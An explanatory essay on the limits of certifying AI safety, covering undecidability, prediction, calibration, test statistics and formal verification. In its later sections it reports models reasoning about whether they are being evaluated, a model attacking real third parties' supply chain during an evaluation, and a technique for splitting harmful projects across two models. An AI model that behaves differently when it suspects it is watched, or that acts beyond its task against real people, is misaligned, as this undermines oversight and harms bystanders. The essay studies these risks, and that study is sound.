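*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the halting problem to AI safety by constructing a program that runs another program and harms people only if that program stops. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses Rice's theorem to argue that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI model always behaves as intended. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita,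 2026) goes further and concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate of safety.

The mathematics these papers rely on is sound. Whether it applies to a real AI system depends on the system, the property being checked and the range of programs the grader must handle.

**A fixed network is a finite object.** Rice's theorem concerns programs that can perform any computation, with no limit on memory. A language model with fixed weights and a limited context window accepts only finitely many inputs and does a limited amount of work on each. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a grader could settle any precisely defined question about such a network by trying every input. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), which presents a different impossibility result, also acknowledges that its result probably doesn't apply directly to practical language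 models.

Trying every input is impossible in practice. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has 10^5000 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. Cleverer methods can help, but *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites proofs that even simple questions about common types of neural network are NP-hard. Nobody knows a method that solves NP-hard problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

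An agent is less clearly finite, because it calls a model repeatedly and may save notes between calls. With unlimited storage, it could in principle perform any computation, and Rice's theorem would apply. If its storage is fixed and it receives no outside input, it has finitely many states, though far too many to examine.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo et al., 2025) recommends building AI systems that always stop, and says that this makes alignment decidable. A fixed limit on the number of steps does make it decidable, because the system can then read only a limited amount of input. A guarantee that the system will eventually stop is not enough, because no general method can decide whether a program that always stops also always returns 0.

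Gumbau Mezquita objects that limiting programs to finite hardware doesn't solve the problem, because a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no program can certify a property across all possible finite configurations. But Gumbau Mezquita also grants that the question is decidable for any single configuration, and developers only need to certify the systems they run. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a system that modifies itself may turn into a different one. If it stays on the same hardware, however, the original and all its later versions are part of one finite system. The objection works only if the system can acquire memory without limit.

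**The property has to be precise.** *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives two examples of precise properties: an agent stays within its refund limit, and it uses only approved services. Both concern an agent's actions rather than its final output, but Pérez-Acle's theorems cover actions too, so no grader can decide either property for all possible programs.

A program cannot decide whether "the agent is safe" until someone specifies which outputs are acceptable, because until then there is no definite question to decide. Melo and colleagues assume that someone has already supplied a function that judges whether each output is acceptable, and they recognise that defining this function is the main practical difficulty. The lack of a specification would remain an obstacle even if computers could solve the halting problem.

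Some properties are precise but depend on more than inputs and outputs. Fox points out that if we call a machine intelligent only when it answers in a reasonable time, two machines that give identical answers may differ in intelligence. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to such a property, so Fox rejects Alfonseca and colleagues' claim to have shown that intelligence is undecidable. Fox's objection doesn't show that intelligence is decidable, because some properties involving time are undecidable. Others are easy to decide, such as whether a program stops within 1,000 steps on a given input.

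**Developers rarely need to judge all programs.** Melo and colleagues emphasise that their result concerns arbitrary models. They propose starting with components that are proven to behave well and combining them in ways that preserve that behaviour. They also describe a filter that checks every output and replaces bad ones with a harmless default. The filter works for any model that always stops, if somebody can write the function that judges outputs and supply a default that is always acceptable.

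A service that runs code from anyone is much closer to the theorem's setting, because an attacker can study the grader before choosing a program. Even then, the service can reject any program its grader can't analyze. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) describes a choice between restricting what programs can express and accepting that no grader can decide every case. A grader that abstains is a workable compromise if users can do without the programs it rejects.

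### Systems that change themselves

An example in Gumbau Mezquita's paper on self-modification contradicts the paper's claim that, for any rule of self-modification meeting certain conditions, no program can decide whether a system that is safe now will be safe after its next change. In the example, a program is "safe" if it answers every input, and the change removes its answers to all inputs except 0. The next version is therefore never safe, so a grader that always outputs "no" is always correct.

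The paper actually proves that no program can decide whether the change leaves a system's safety status the same. In the example, the status stays the same only if the system was already unsafe. The difficulty comes entirely from not knowing whether the system is safe now, but the paper's claim is about a system whose current status is known.

Other kinds of change can make the question undecidable. For example, the next version could run some program p and open the safe if p stops. But constant change doesn't always prevent certification. Suppose the first version of a program answers every request with 1, the second with 2, and so on. Its behaviour changes forever, but a short proof shows that no version opens the safe. A developer could also require a proof before each change that the new version won't open the safe, but this would block safe changes that nobody manages to prove safe.

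Another of the paper's theorems concerns graders that sample a system's behaviour without reading its code. For any such grader, the paper constructs a system that behaves well on the inputs the grader examines and badly on all others. The theorem is correct, and it explains why no test can certify behaviour on untested inputs. It does not apply to a grader that reads the code, which could detect the list of special cases in this system.

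Gumbau Mezquita also argues that supervision by another AI cannot help, because an adequate supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises and so just as hard to certify. That may be true of a supervisor that has to predict everything a system could do, but not of a grader that only has to check a proof, since a small proof kernel can check the work of a much more capable model.

### Undecidability or cost?

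The main obstacle to certifying an AI model's output depends on what the output is and what someone wants to know about it.

| Question | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| Is this list in ascending order? | None |
| Does a fixed network ever produce a forbidden word? | Cost: too many inputs |
| Does this program open the safe within T steps? | Cost: up to about T steps |
| Does an arbitrary program ever open the safe? | Undecidability |
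| Will this agent's actions harm anyone? | No precise specification, and an unpredictable environment |

Rice's theorem doesn't prevent a grader from checking a text output's length or format, or whether it contains a given word, because the text is already finished and the grader doesn't have to predict any behaviour. Checking whether the text is true can be much harder, and is undecidable in general for arbitrary mathematical claims.

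When the output is a program, undecidability rules out a grader that is both sound and complete for every program in an ordinary programming language. In practice, limits on time and computing power usually become a problem first. A developer who wants to certify one program can look for a proof, and failing to find one usually doesn't mean that none exists. The developer can also ask the model to write a simpler program, which is an advantage over grading code that somebody else has already chosen.

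An agent's effects depend on other people and systems as well as on its own code. Even a complete analysis of that code would not reveal whether a customer is honest. Some limits are still easy to guarantee without predicting what the agent will try. If the payment system rejects any refund above $100, the agent cannot issue a larger one.

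## How far can a computable predictor foresee outcomes?

Some verdicts are predictions. A grader can check that a list is sorted by reading it, but whether medical advice will help, a forecast will come true or released code will cause harm depends on what happens after the grading. Such a prediction can fail because the output lacks the necessary information, because no program can compute the answer, or because computing it takes too long.

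Missing information is the most common problem. The same advice to take a painkiller may help one patient and harm another whose allergy the conversation never mentioned. No amount of computing can recover the allergy from the text, so the grader needs more facts about the patient. Even after the patient follows the advice, nobody can see how they would have done without it.

In other cases all the information is available, but no program can work out the answer every time. Because of the halting problem, this is true of predicting whether a given program will ever open a safe.

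A grader can have a method for predicting an outcome but lack the computing power to use it. Suppose a program carries an encrypted attachment that runs when someone types the right key. A grader could find out what the attachment does by trying every key, but a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^38 possible values, far too many to try. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there can be models whose harmful content no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless content. They designed these models for the proof, so the result doesn't show how often real filters fail. They also argue that carrying out an action may sometimes be the only way to judge how harmful it is, which wouldn't help a grader meant to prevent the harm.

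### The sequence that always does the opposite

We can write outcomes as a sequence of 1s and 0s, with 1 for advice that helped and 0 for advice that didn't. A predictor reads the outcomes so far and predicts the next one. For any deterministic predictor that always gives an answer, there is a sequence on which it is wrong every time.

A predictor might choose whichever symbol has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie. We can defeat it by finding out what it predicts at each step and writing down the opposite.

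| Step | Sequence so far | Prediction | Actual next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |

The result is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, a simple alternating pattern. A predictor that starts with 1 and then always predicts a change would get this sequence right, but the same procedure would defeat it with 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. A predictor that handles both sequences would fail on a third.

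A short program can generate the defeating sequence. It runs the predictor on everything written so far, writes the opposite of the predicted symbol and repeats. Each step finishes because the predictor always outputs a prediction. The sequence is therefore computable, and another predictor could get every symbol right by running the same program.

Giving probabilities instead of definite answers doesn't help a predictor much. Legg (2006) points out in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that a sequence can always continue with the symbol the predictor considers less likely, so the predictor does no better than guessing.

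Producing such a sequence requires knowing or calculating the predictions and reacting to them, which the weather doesn't do. An attacker with a copy of a malware detector can do it by running the detector on each draft of a program and releasing only a version that passes.

### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

Past outcomes alone do not determine future ones. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of an unknown rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in that range. Suppose we observe that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. About 3 × 10^20 rules fit these observations, including the natural guess that every number stays unchanged, and equal numbers of them give each possible result for 0. A predictor that treats all these rules as equally likely therefore learns nothing about the numbers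 it hasn't seen. To predict their results better than chance, it has to start by assigning some rules a higher probability than others.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a preference for short programs. His ideal predictor considers every program that could be generating the sequence and gives a program of k bits a starting weight of about 2^−k. It drops the programs that contradict the data and predicts by a weighted vote of the rest. (Programs that give probabilities lose weight gradually.)

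Suppose that after 1, 0, 1, 0 only two programs remain. A 10-bit program continues the alternation, and a 13-bit program writes 0 from then on. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the predictor gives a probability of 8/9, or 89%, that the next symbol is 1. If it is 1, the predictor eliminates the longer program.

If some program of k bits generates the sequence, this predictor makes at most about 1.4 × k errors in total, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). For a 1,000-bit program, that is at most about 1,400 errors, even if the sequence never ends.

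Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof of a related guarantee. Suppose one of the competing predictors has starting weight w and assigns probability μ(x) to the whole sequence x. The combined predictor's probability for x is a sum that includes wμ(x), so it is at least wμ(x). If each predictor's loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened, the combined predictor's total loss exceeds that competitor's by at most −log₂ w, however long the sequence. For a weight of 2^−k, this is k bits.

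No program can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly. Some of the programs in the vote will run forever without writing another symbol, and identifying them all would require solving the halting problem. The opposite-doing sequence gives a more direct proof. Solomonoff's predictor eventually learns every computable sequence. If the predictor were computable, the sequence that does the opposite of its predictions would be computable too, and the predictor would never learn it. Sterkenburg traces this argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a universal formal method for learning from evidence.

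A computable predictor can approximate the ideal by considering only programs of limited length and running time. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes training neural networks on sequences from such programs, so that the networks learn to make similar predictions. Ebtekar and colleagues see evidence that leading AI systems already roughly approximate the ideal.

No computable approximation of Solomonoff prediction, however good, has all of the ideal's guarantees. The ideal's predictions depend on the programming language used to measure program length, and the usual defence is that predictions based on different languages converge given enough data. Neth (2022) objects in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that the predictions of computable approximations do not always converge in this way. For every computable approximation, there is also a sequence that always does the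 opposite of what the approximation predicts.

Even the ideal predictor can't foresee the next toss of a fair coin. It can learn only that the chance of heads is 50%, because the earlier tosses contain no other information about the next one.

### Powerful predictors must be complex

No program can learn every computable sequence, and Legg proved that no small program can learn even all the reasonably simple ones. He measures the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that generates it, and that of a predictor by the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. A predictor has learned a sequence if it makes no more mistakes after some point.

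A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. To prove this, take any such predictor p, with complexity K. A program made of p and a few extra instructions can generate a sequence in which every term is the opposite of what p predicts, so the sequence's complexity is at most K plus a small constant. Since p never learns this sequence, its complexity must be greater than n. K is therefore at least n minus the constant.

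Predictors of about this size do exist. One stores the number of programs of n bits or fewer that write symbols forever, and uses it to work out which programs to base its predictions on. But no general method can calculate this number from n. If one could, a much smaller predictor could calculate the number instead of storing it, which would contradict the theorem.

It may also be impossible to certify that a predictor can learn every sequence up to a given complexity. Legg showed that any consistent formal system able to express such claims has a complexity limit above which it can't prove them for any particular predictor. He estimates that the limit is around 1,000 bits (125 bytes) for reasonable systems.

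A large program can be easy for a small grader to predict. For example, if a program writes a million random symbols and then 0 forever, a predictor that always predicts 0 will eventually be right every time. But the theorem implies that for any small grader, some program of about the same size produces a sequence that the grader never learns to predict, and a large model could contain that program.

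A predictor's speed matters more than its size. Legg describes a small predictor that learns every sequence whose nth symbol, from some point on, takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. Practically any sequence that a real system could produce meets this condition. After seeing n symbols, the predictor runs all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and uses the first one that fits the data to predict the next symbol. Predicting the 101st symbol could take up to about 6 × 10^60 steps.

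Similar theorems hold when complexity includes computing time, because writing the opposite of a prediction takes only slightly longer than making the prediction. A grader that is both smaller and faster than a model therefore can't predict everything such a model could do. This seriously limits a grader that has to approve a model's future behaviour, but matters less for one that only checks finished outputs, such as a proof kernel.

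### Can forecasts at least be calibrated?

A forecaster who can't always be right might still give reliable odds. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) calls a forecaster well calibrated if, in the long run, events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. He proved that a forecaster who consistently follows the rules of probability must expect to be well calibrated.

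That expectation can be wrong. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) showed that no such forecaster is calibrated on every possible sequence. In the paper's counterexample, the true chance of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it. For instance, if the forecast is 20%, the true chance is 70%.

Dawid published a simpler counterexample the same year, in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. It rains on every day with a 30% forecast, for example, and on no day with a 60% forecast, so the forecasts are badly calibrated however the forecaster adjusts them.

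Researchers disagree about how much such failures matter. A consistent forecaster assigns its own failures a total probability of zero, which Dawid took as a sign that they are rare. But Belot (2013) proved in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* that, by a standard measure from topology, a given forecaster fails on all but a rare set of sequences. We can't infer from either measure which sequences the world produces.

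Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, avoided this problem by letting the forecaster choose at random. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to forecast a 49% or 51% chance of rain. If the weather is settled before the coin lands, it can't follow the rule "rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%". Foster and Vohra proved that a suitable randomised method is almost certain to be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather.

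They later gave a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against nature. Suppose nature had to announce its strategy first, including any randomness in it. The forecaster could then calculate the true chance of rain each day, round it to, say, the nearest 10%, and be nearly calibrated after enough days. The minimax theorem implies that a forecaster who may randomise can do equally well without knowing nature's strategy. Hart (2022) shows that N³ days are enough for a calibration error of at most 1/N. By this bound, 1,000 days are enough for an error of at most 10 percentage points, and a million days, or about 2,700 years, are enough for an error of at most one percentage point.

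The results from 1985 and 1998 are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about what the weather can depend on. As Belot notes, randomising the forecasts makes no difference if each day's weather can depend on the forecast issued that day. Similarly, adding randomness to a grader's risk scores doesn't protect the grader if attackers can see a program's score before deciding whether to use it.

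### Calibrated forecasts can be useless

Calibration is a property of a long record of forecasts, so we can infer little from it about any one case. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain tomorrow is consistent with either outcome. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day.

| | Forecast on rainy days | Forecast on dry days | Calibration error | Brier score |
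|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Forecaster B | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but only A's forecasts help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), distinguishes them. It is the sum of a calibration error and a measure of how mixed the outcomes are among days with the same forecast, which a forecaster needs knowledge of the weather to lower.

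Calibration is the easier part of the score to improve. Foster and Hart prove that a forecaster can remove the calibration part, in the long run, by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. If it rained on 40% of the earlier days with a 70% forecast, the forecaster changes the next 70% forecast to 40%. This correction doesn't help distinguish wet days from dry ones among days with the same original forecast.

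A safety classifier can have the same weakness. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are harmful and a classifier gives every output a 2% chance of being harmful, it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help find the 20. Its Brier score of about 0.02 looks excellent only because harmful outputs are rare.

A cleverer test of the forecasts doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) describe a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that end after a fixed number of days and almost always pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. For any such test, a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can randomise their forecasts in a way that is just as likely to pass. For example, whether or not it rains, a one-day test can't fail someone who forecasts a 70% chance of rain without risking failing an expert who knows that 70% is the true chance.

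A strict pass mark on the Brier score would avoid this, but it would also fail experts whose subject is unpredictable. Nobody can expect to score better than 0.25 when forecasting flips of a fair coin. Comparing the scores of several forecasters on the same questions is more informative.

### How AI forecasters do in practice

In head-to-head forecasting contests, AI systems now do about as well as some of the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 93% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

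Professionals still had an edge in the individual rankings, where they took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before. Choosing the right AI systems also mattered, since a team of all 274 scored 12 points per question below the professionals.

Other comparisons give similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on a different set of questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville writes that language models are now close to the best people on social and political questions, though a year earlier he had written that they couldn't compete. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the public rankings support him. In August 2026, AI systems held five of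 the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup, including first.

These results don't conflict with the theorems, which concern the worst possible sequence. One question in the spring contest asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026, and Tesla doesn't choose that number to contradict a program's forecast. Most questions people ask about the future are probably more like this one than like a sequence that does the opposite of each prediction.

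Forecasting records are weaker evidence about whether released code will cause harm. Attackers can respond to a grader's decisions, and some harm never comes to light, so the grader's past predictions are hard to check. Even a well-calibrated grader leaves a difficult decision. If it gives each of 100 programs a 5% chance of causing serious harm, about five will probably do so, but the scores don't show which ones.

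## Can passing grades certify that a model is safe?

Passing grades can't certify that a model is safe. At best they put an upper limit on how often it fails, and the limit covers only failures that the grader recognises, under conditions like those of the test. A grade applies to an output that already exists, whereas "this model is safe" is usually a claim about every output the model will ever produce.

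Grading each output before anyone acts on it narrows the gap between passing grades and safety, but the grader must then recognise harm before it happens, which is often the hardest part. An error rate of one in a thousand may be excellent for a model doing sums, but not for an agent whose errors delete customer databases.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model passes all n safety tests. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, because a higher rate would produce no failures less than one time in 20. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

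Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommended it to surgeons who report no complications. After 30 operations without a complication, the true complication rate could still be about 10%.

An AI model that passes all 3,000 trials could still have a failure rate as high as 0.1%. At ten million uses a day, that is up to 10,000 failures a day. If the grader misses half of the failures, the true rate is twice the detected rate, so the bound doubles. More generally, if the grader accepts a share f of bad outputs, the bound after n trials with no detected failures is 3/(n(1 − f)). If the grader always misses some kind of failure, f is 1 for that kind and the tests give no bound on its rate.

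| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at ten million uses | If the grader misses half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 | 200 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 | 2 |

These are upper limits, not forecasts. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that 95% bounds can mislead when used in further calculations, and that supposedly neutral starting assumptions can lead to conflicting conclusions. If every failure rate is assumed equally likely before the test, 3,000 clean trials imply an average of about 3,300 failures a day. Another standard assumption, which gives more weight to extreme rates, implies about 1,700 from the same data. The paper recommends using what is already known before the test, which for an AI model might include its predecessors' failure rates.

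### Testing for very high reliability

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered aircraft software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, waiting for a single failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Extrapolating from earlier repairs didn't help much. For one program, their model implied that 23 bugs had to be removed to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

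Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by a different route. If little is known about a system beforehand, a long run without failures gives only about an even chance of another failure-free run of the same length. If every failure rate was equally likely at the start, the chance that m more trials are failure-free after n failure-free ones is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 3,000 failure-free trials, the chance that the next 3,000 are also failure-free is about 50%, and the chance that the next ten million are is about 0.03%.

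AI models are easier to test than aircraft in that a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Butler and Finelli allow for this kind of exception. They calculate that a system that receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, could meet their target after about 1.3 years of testing. A large AI company could afford to test a model on thirty million short questions. If each trial were an hour of work by an agent, 10,000 agents would need about four months, and people or automated graders would have to check all of their work. The evidence would cover only one version of the model, which the developer might already have replaced.

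### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Several recent methods try to estimate rare failures without waiting for them to happen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a prompt the model refuses once may get a harmful answer on the hundredth attempt. They estimate the probability of a harmful answer for each prompt in a small test set. When these probabilities are rescaled as −log(−log p), the highest ones rise in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit a line to the top ten and extend it to estimate the highest probabilities in a much larger set.

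Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. That accuracy is useful for deciding whether to delay a release, but a factor of ten either way is a wide margin for a safety guarantee. They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single prompt is very dangerous. For example, if 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

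Another approach is to make a rare failure more common, measure its rate, and use that to estimate the original rate. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained a small model to use a secure function when comparing secret tokens. Very occasionally it still used an ordinary equality test, which can leak the secret. Two thousand attempts usually produced no failures either before or after the training, so direct testing couldn't show whether the training had helped.

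The researchers reversed the change that training had made to the probability of each next token, and continued past the original model until failures were frequent. They measured the failure rate there and how quickly it was changing, then extrapolated back to the trained model. For 37 of 41 targets, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. About 1,000 graded outputs were enough to estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000. The method needs the token probabilities of both the original and the trained model, so an outsider with only ordinary access can't use it.

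*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) alters a copy of the model so that it fails more often, then corrects for the alteration. If the altered copy writes a particular bad output once in 100 attempts and the original would write it once in a million, each appearance counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. This worked for events as rare as one in a billion, but the researchers tested it only on two small models. If the altered copy rarely produces some kind of failure that the original does produce, the estimate may leave that kind out and be badly wrong. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) instead samples only from the original model and makes more attempts to continue unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards failure.

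All of these methods need someone to define the failure first and a grader that can recognise it. They make a known danger easier to measure, but they don't help with a danger nobody has thought of. They also rely on people using the model much as the testers did.

### Trials that are not independent or not realistic

The n in the rule of three counts independent trials, and a large test can contain few of them. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) sampled 9,000 answers per model, 100 for each of 90 prompts. If all 9,000 answers from such a test were safe, the bound on the failure rate for those 90 prompts would be about 0.03%. But if the danger lies in a few unusual prompts that nearly always cause a failure, the test contains only 90 independent trials, and up to about 3.3% of the prompts people use could be of this kind.

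Retraining can also make a clean result misleading. If a developer finds failures, retrains the model and repeats the same tests, the model may pass only because it has learned those cases. The developer would need new test cases to apply the rule of three.

Conditions in use can differ from those in the test even when the trials are independent. Jones and colleagues did not study this difference, but they note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. If ordinary prompts never cause a failure, but one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time, the overall failure rate is 0.05%, or 5,000 failures a day at ten million uses a day. No number of tests with ordinary prompts would reveal these failures. Attackers also share what works, so a failure that was rare last week can become common without any change to the model.

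Testing with attacks is therefore essential, but its results are harder to turn into a failure rate. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible. If testers find none, the strength of that evidence depends on their skill, and there is no standard way to convert skill into a sample size n.

### Models that recognise tests

Unlike aircraft software, a language model might behave differently because it suspects that someone is watching. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, discusses this problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in 96% of the episodes in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

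The 96% figure counts episodes in which the model considered whether it was in a test. It doesn't show that the model decided it was, or that it behaved differently as a result. A careful person might also wonder whether a strange request is a test and still do what they would have done anyway.

Even so, the 96% figure makes clean results much harder to interpret. On the most pessimistic reading, only the other 4% of episodes are evidence about how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. That leaves 120 of 3,000 clean trials, which raises the upper bound from 0.1% to 2.5%. The right bound is probably lower than 2.5%, but we can't tell how much lower from the 96% figure alone.

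Anthropic has published a figure that comes closer to measuring an effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which investigators examined the model's internal activity as well as its words. They found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped one of its choices in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts and 36% of Claude Opus 5.5's. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour, which seems to be what matters most. A direct way to estimate it would be to make the same task look more or less like a test and compare the results.

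According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the outside evaluator Apollo Research saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, without good reason, that its targets were part of the exercise. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators not to dismiss bad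 behaviour in a test on the grounds that the model thought everything was simulated.

### Code that works but is not secure

A model's output can be correct but unsafe, even when the grader makes no mistakes. Reichherzer and colleagues give an example of two ways to compare secret tokens that differ in safety. Both return the same answer for every pair of tokens, so no test that checks only the answers can distinguish them.

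They differ in how long they take. An ordinary comparison may stop at the first character that differs, so a guess with the right first character takes slightly longer to reject. An attacker who can measure this finds the first character, then the second, and so on. For a token of 16 characters with 16 possible values each, that takes at most 256 different guesses, although the attacker may have to repeat each one many times to measure the delay. Guessing the whole token at once could take about 2 × 10^19 guesses.

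Most insecure code fails in a more ordinary way, by mishandling inputs that somebody has designed to break it. Functional tests can miss this because they mostly check that the program does what it should for expected inputs. A login page can accept every correct password and reject every wrong one in the tests, yet let in an attacker who types a fragment of database code instead of a name.

BaxBench, which Mark Vero and colleagues released in 2025, tests both whether code works and whether it is secure. Models write the server side of small web applications, and the grader runs functional tests and then real attacks. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, wrote working code for 62% of the tasks. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked. SusVibes, a benchmark from late 2025, uses 200 feature requests from real projects. An agent based on Claude Sonnet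 4 produced working code for 61% of them, but only 10.5% of its solutions were secure, so about five in six working solutions were insecure.

Neither figure is an estimate for today's code, because both come from old models and SusVibes chose tasks on which human programmers had introduced a vulnerability. The gap between the two kinds of test is more likely to last than either figure. As with any test, surviving these attacks doesn't show that a program is secure.

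### Harm that is not visible in the output

A grader sometimes cannot tell from an output alone whether it is harmful, because the harm depends on who uses it. For example, a network's owner can run a script that scans for weak passwords as routine maintenance, and a stranger can run the same script to prepare for a break-in.

A grader that sees only the text must give the same verdict whether a legitimate user or an attacker asked for the script. If 1% of the people who ask for it intend to misuse it, accepting it helps 99 legitimate users and one attacker in every 100, and rejecting it denies the script to all of them. A better classifier wouldn't help, because the text doesn't contain the missing information, as with the patient whose allergy the conversation never mentioned. A company can gather some of that information, for example by checking whether the user controls the network, but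 this moves part of the problem from grading to identity checks, which people can also deceive.

Harm can also be spread over several outputs. In a 2024 study, Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed how an attacker can divide a harmful project between two models. The stronger model does the difficult parts, which look innocent, and a weaker model with fewer restrictions does the rest. Each answer from the stronger model may deserve its passing grade, because the harm comes from the combined outputs, which that model's developer never sees.

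The AISI incident poses the same problem for a grader. To tell whether the attack was a legitimate move in an exercise or an attempt to harm someone, the grader would have had to check outside the transcript whether the targets were real.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Since testing can't cover every future output, some researchers want to replace it with proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate may be a strict proof or a bound on the probability of harm.

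A proof is attractive because it covers every case within the world model, including cases no tester would have tried, and because it holds whether or not the AI recognises tests. If an AI system controls a machine that makes DNA to order, for instance, a program could block any action without a certificate.

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, someone would need a model of what it does in a human body, and nobody has one that is close to good enough. The same is true of most threats people worry about. Even with a good model, a proof would depend on accurate measurements of the actual equipment, and someone would have to keep inspecting the machine to know that the certificate still applied. Dickson also doubted that AI would make such modelling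 feasible soon enough to help.

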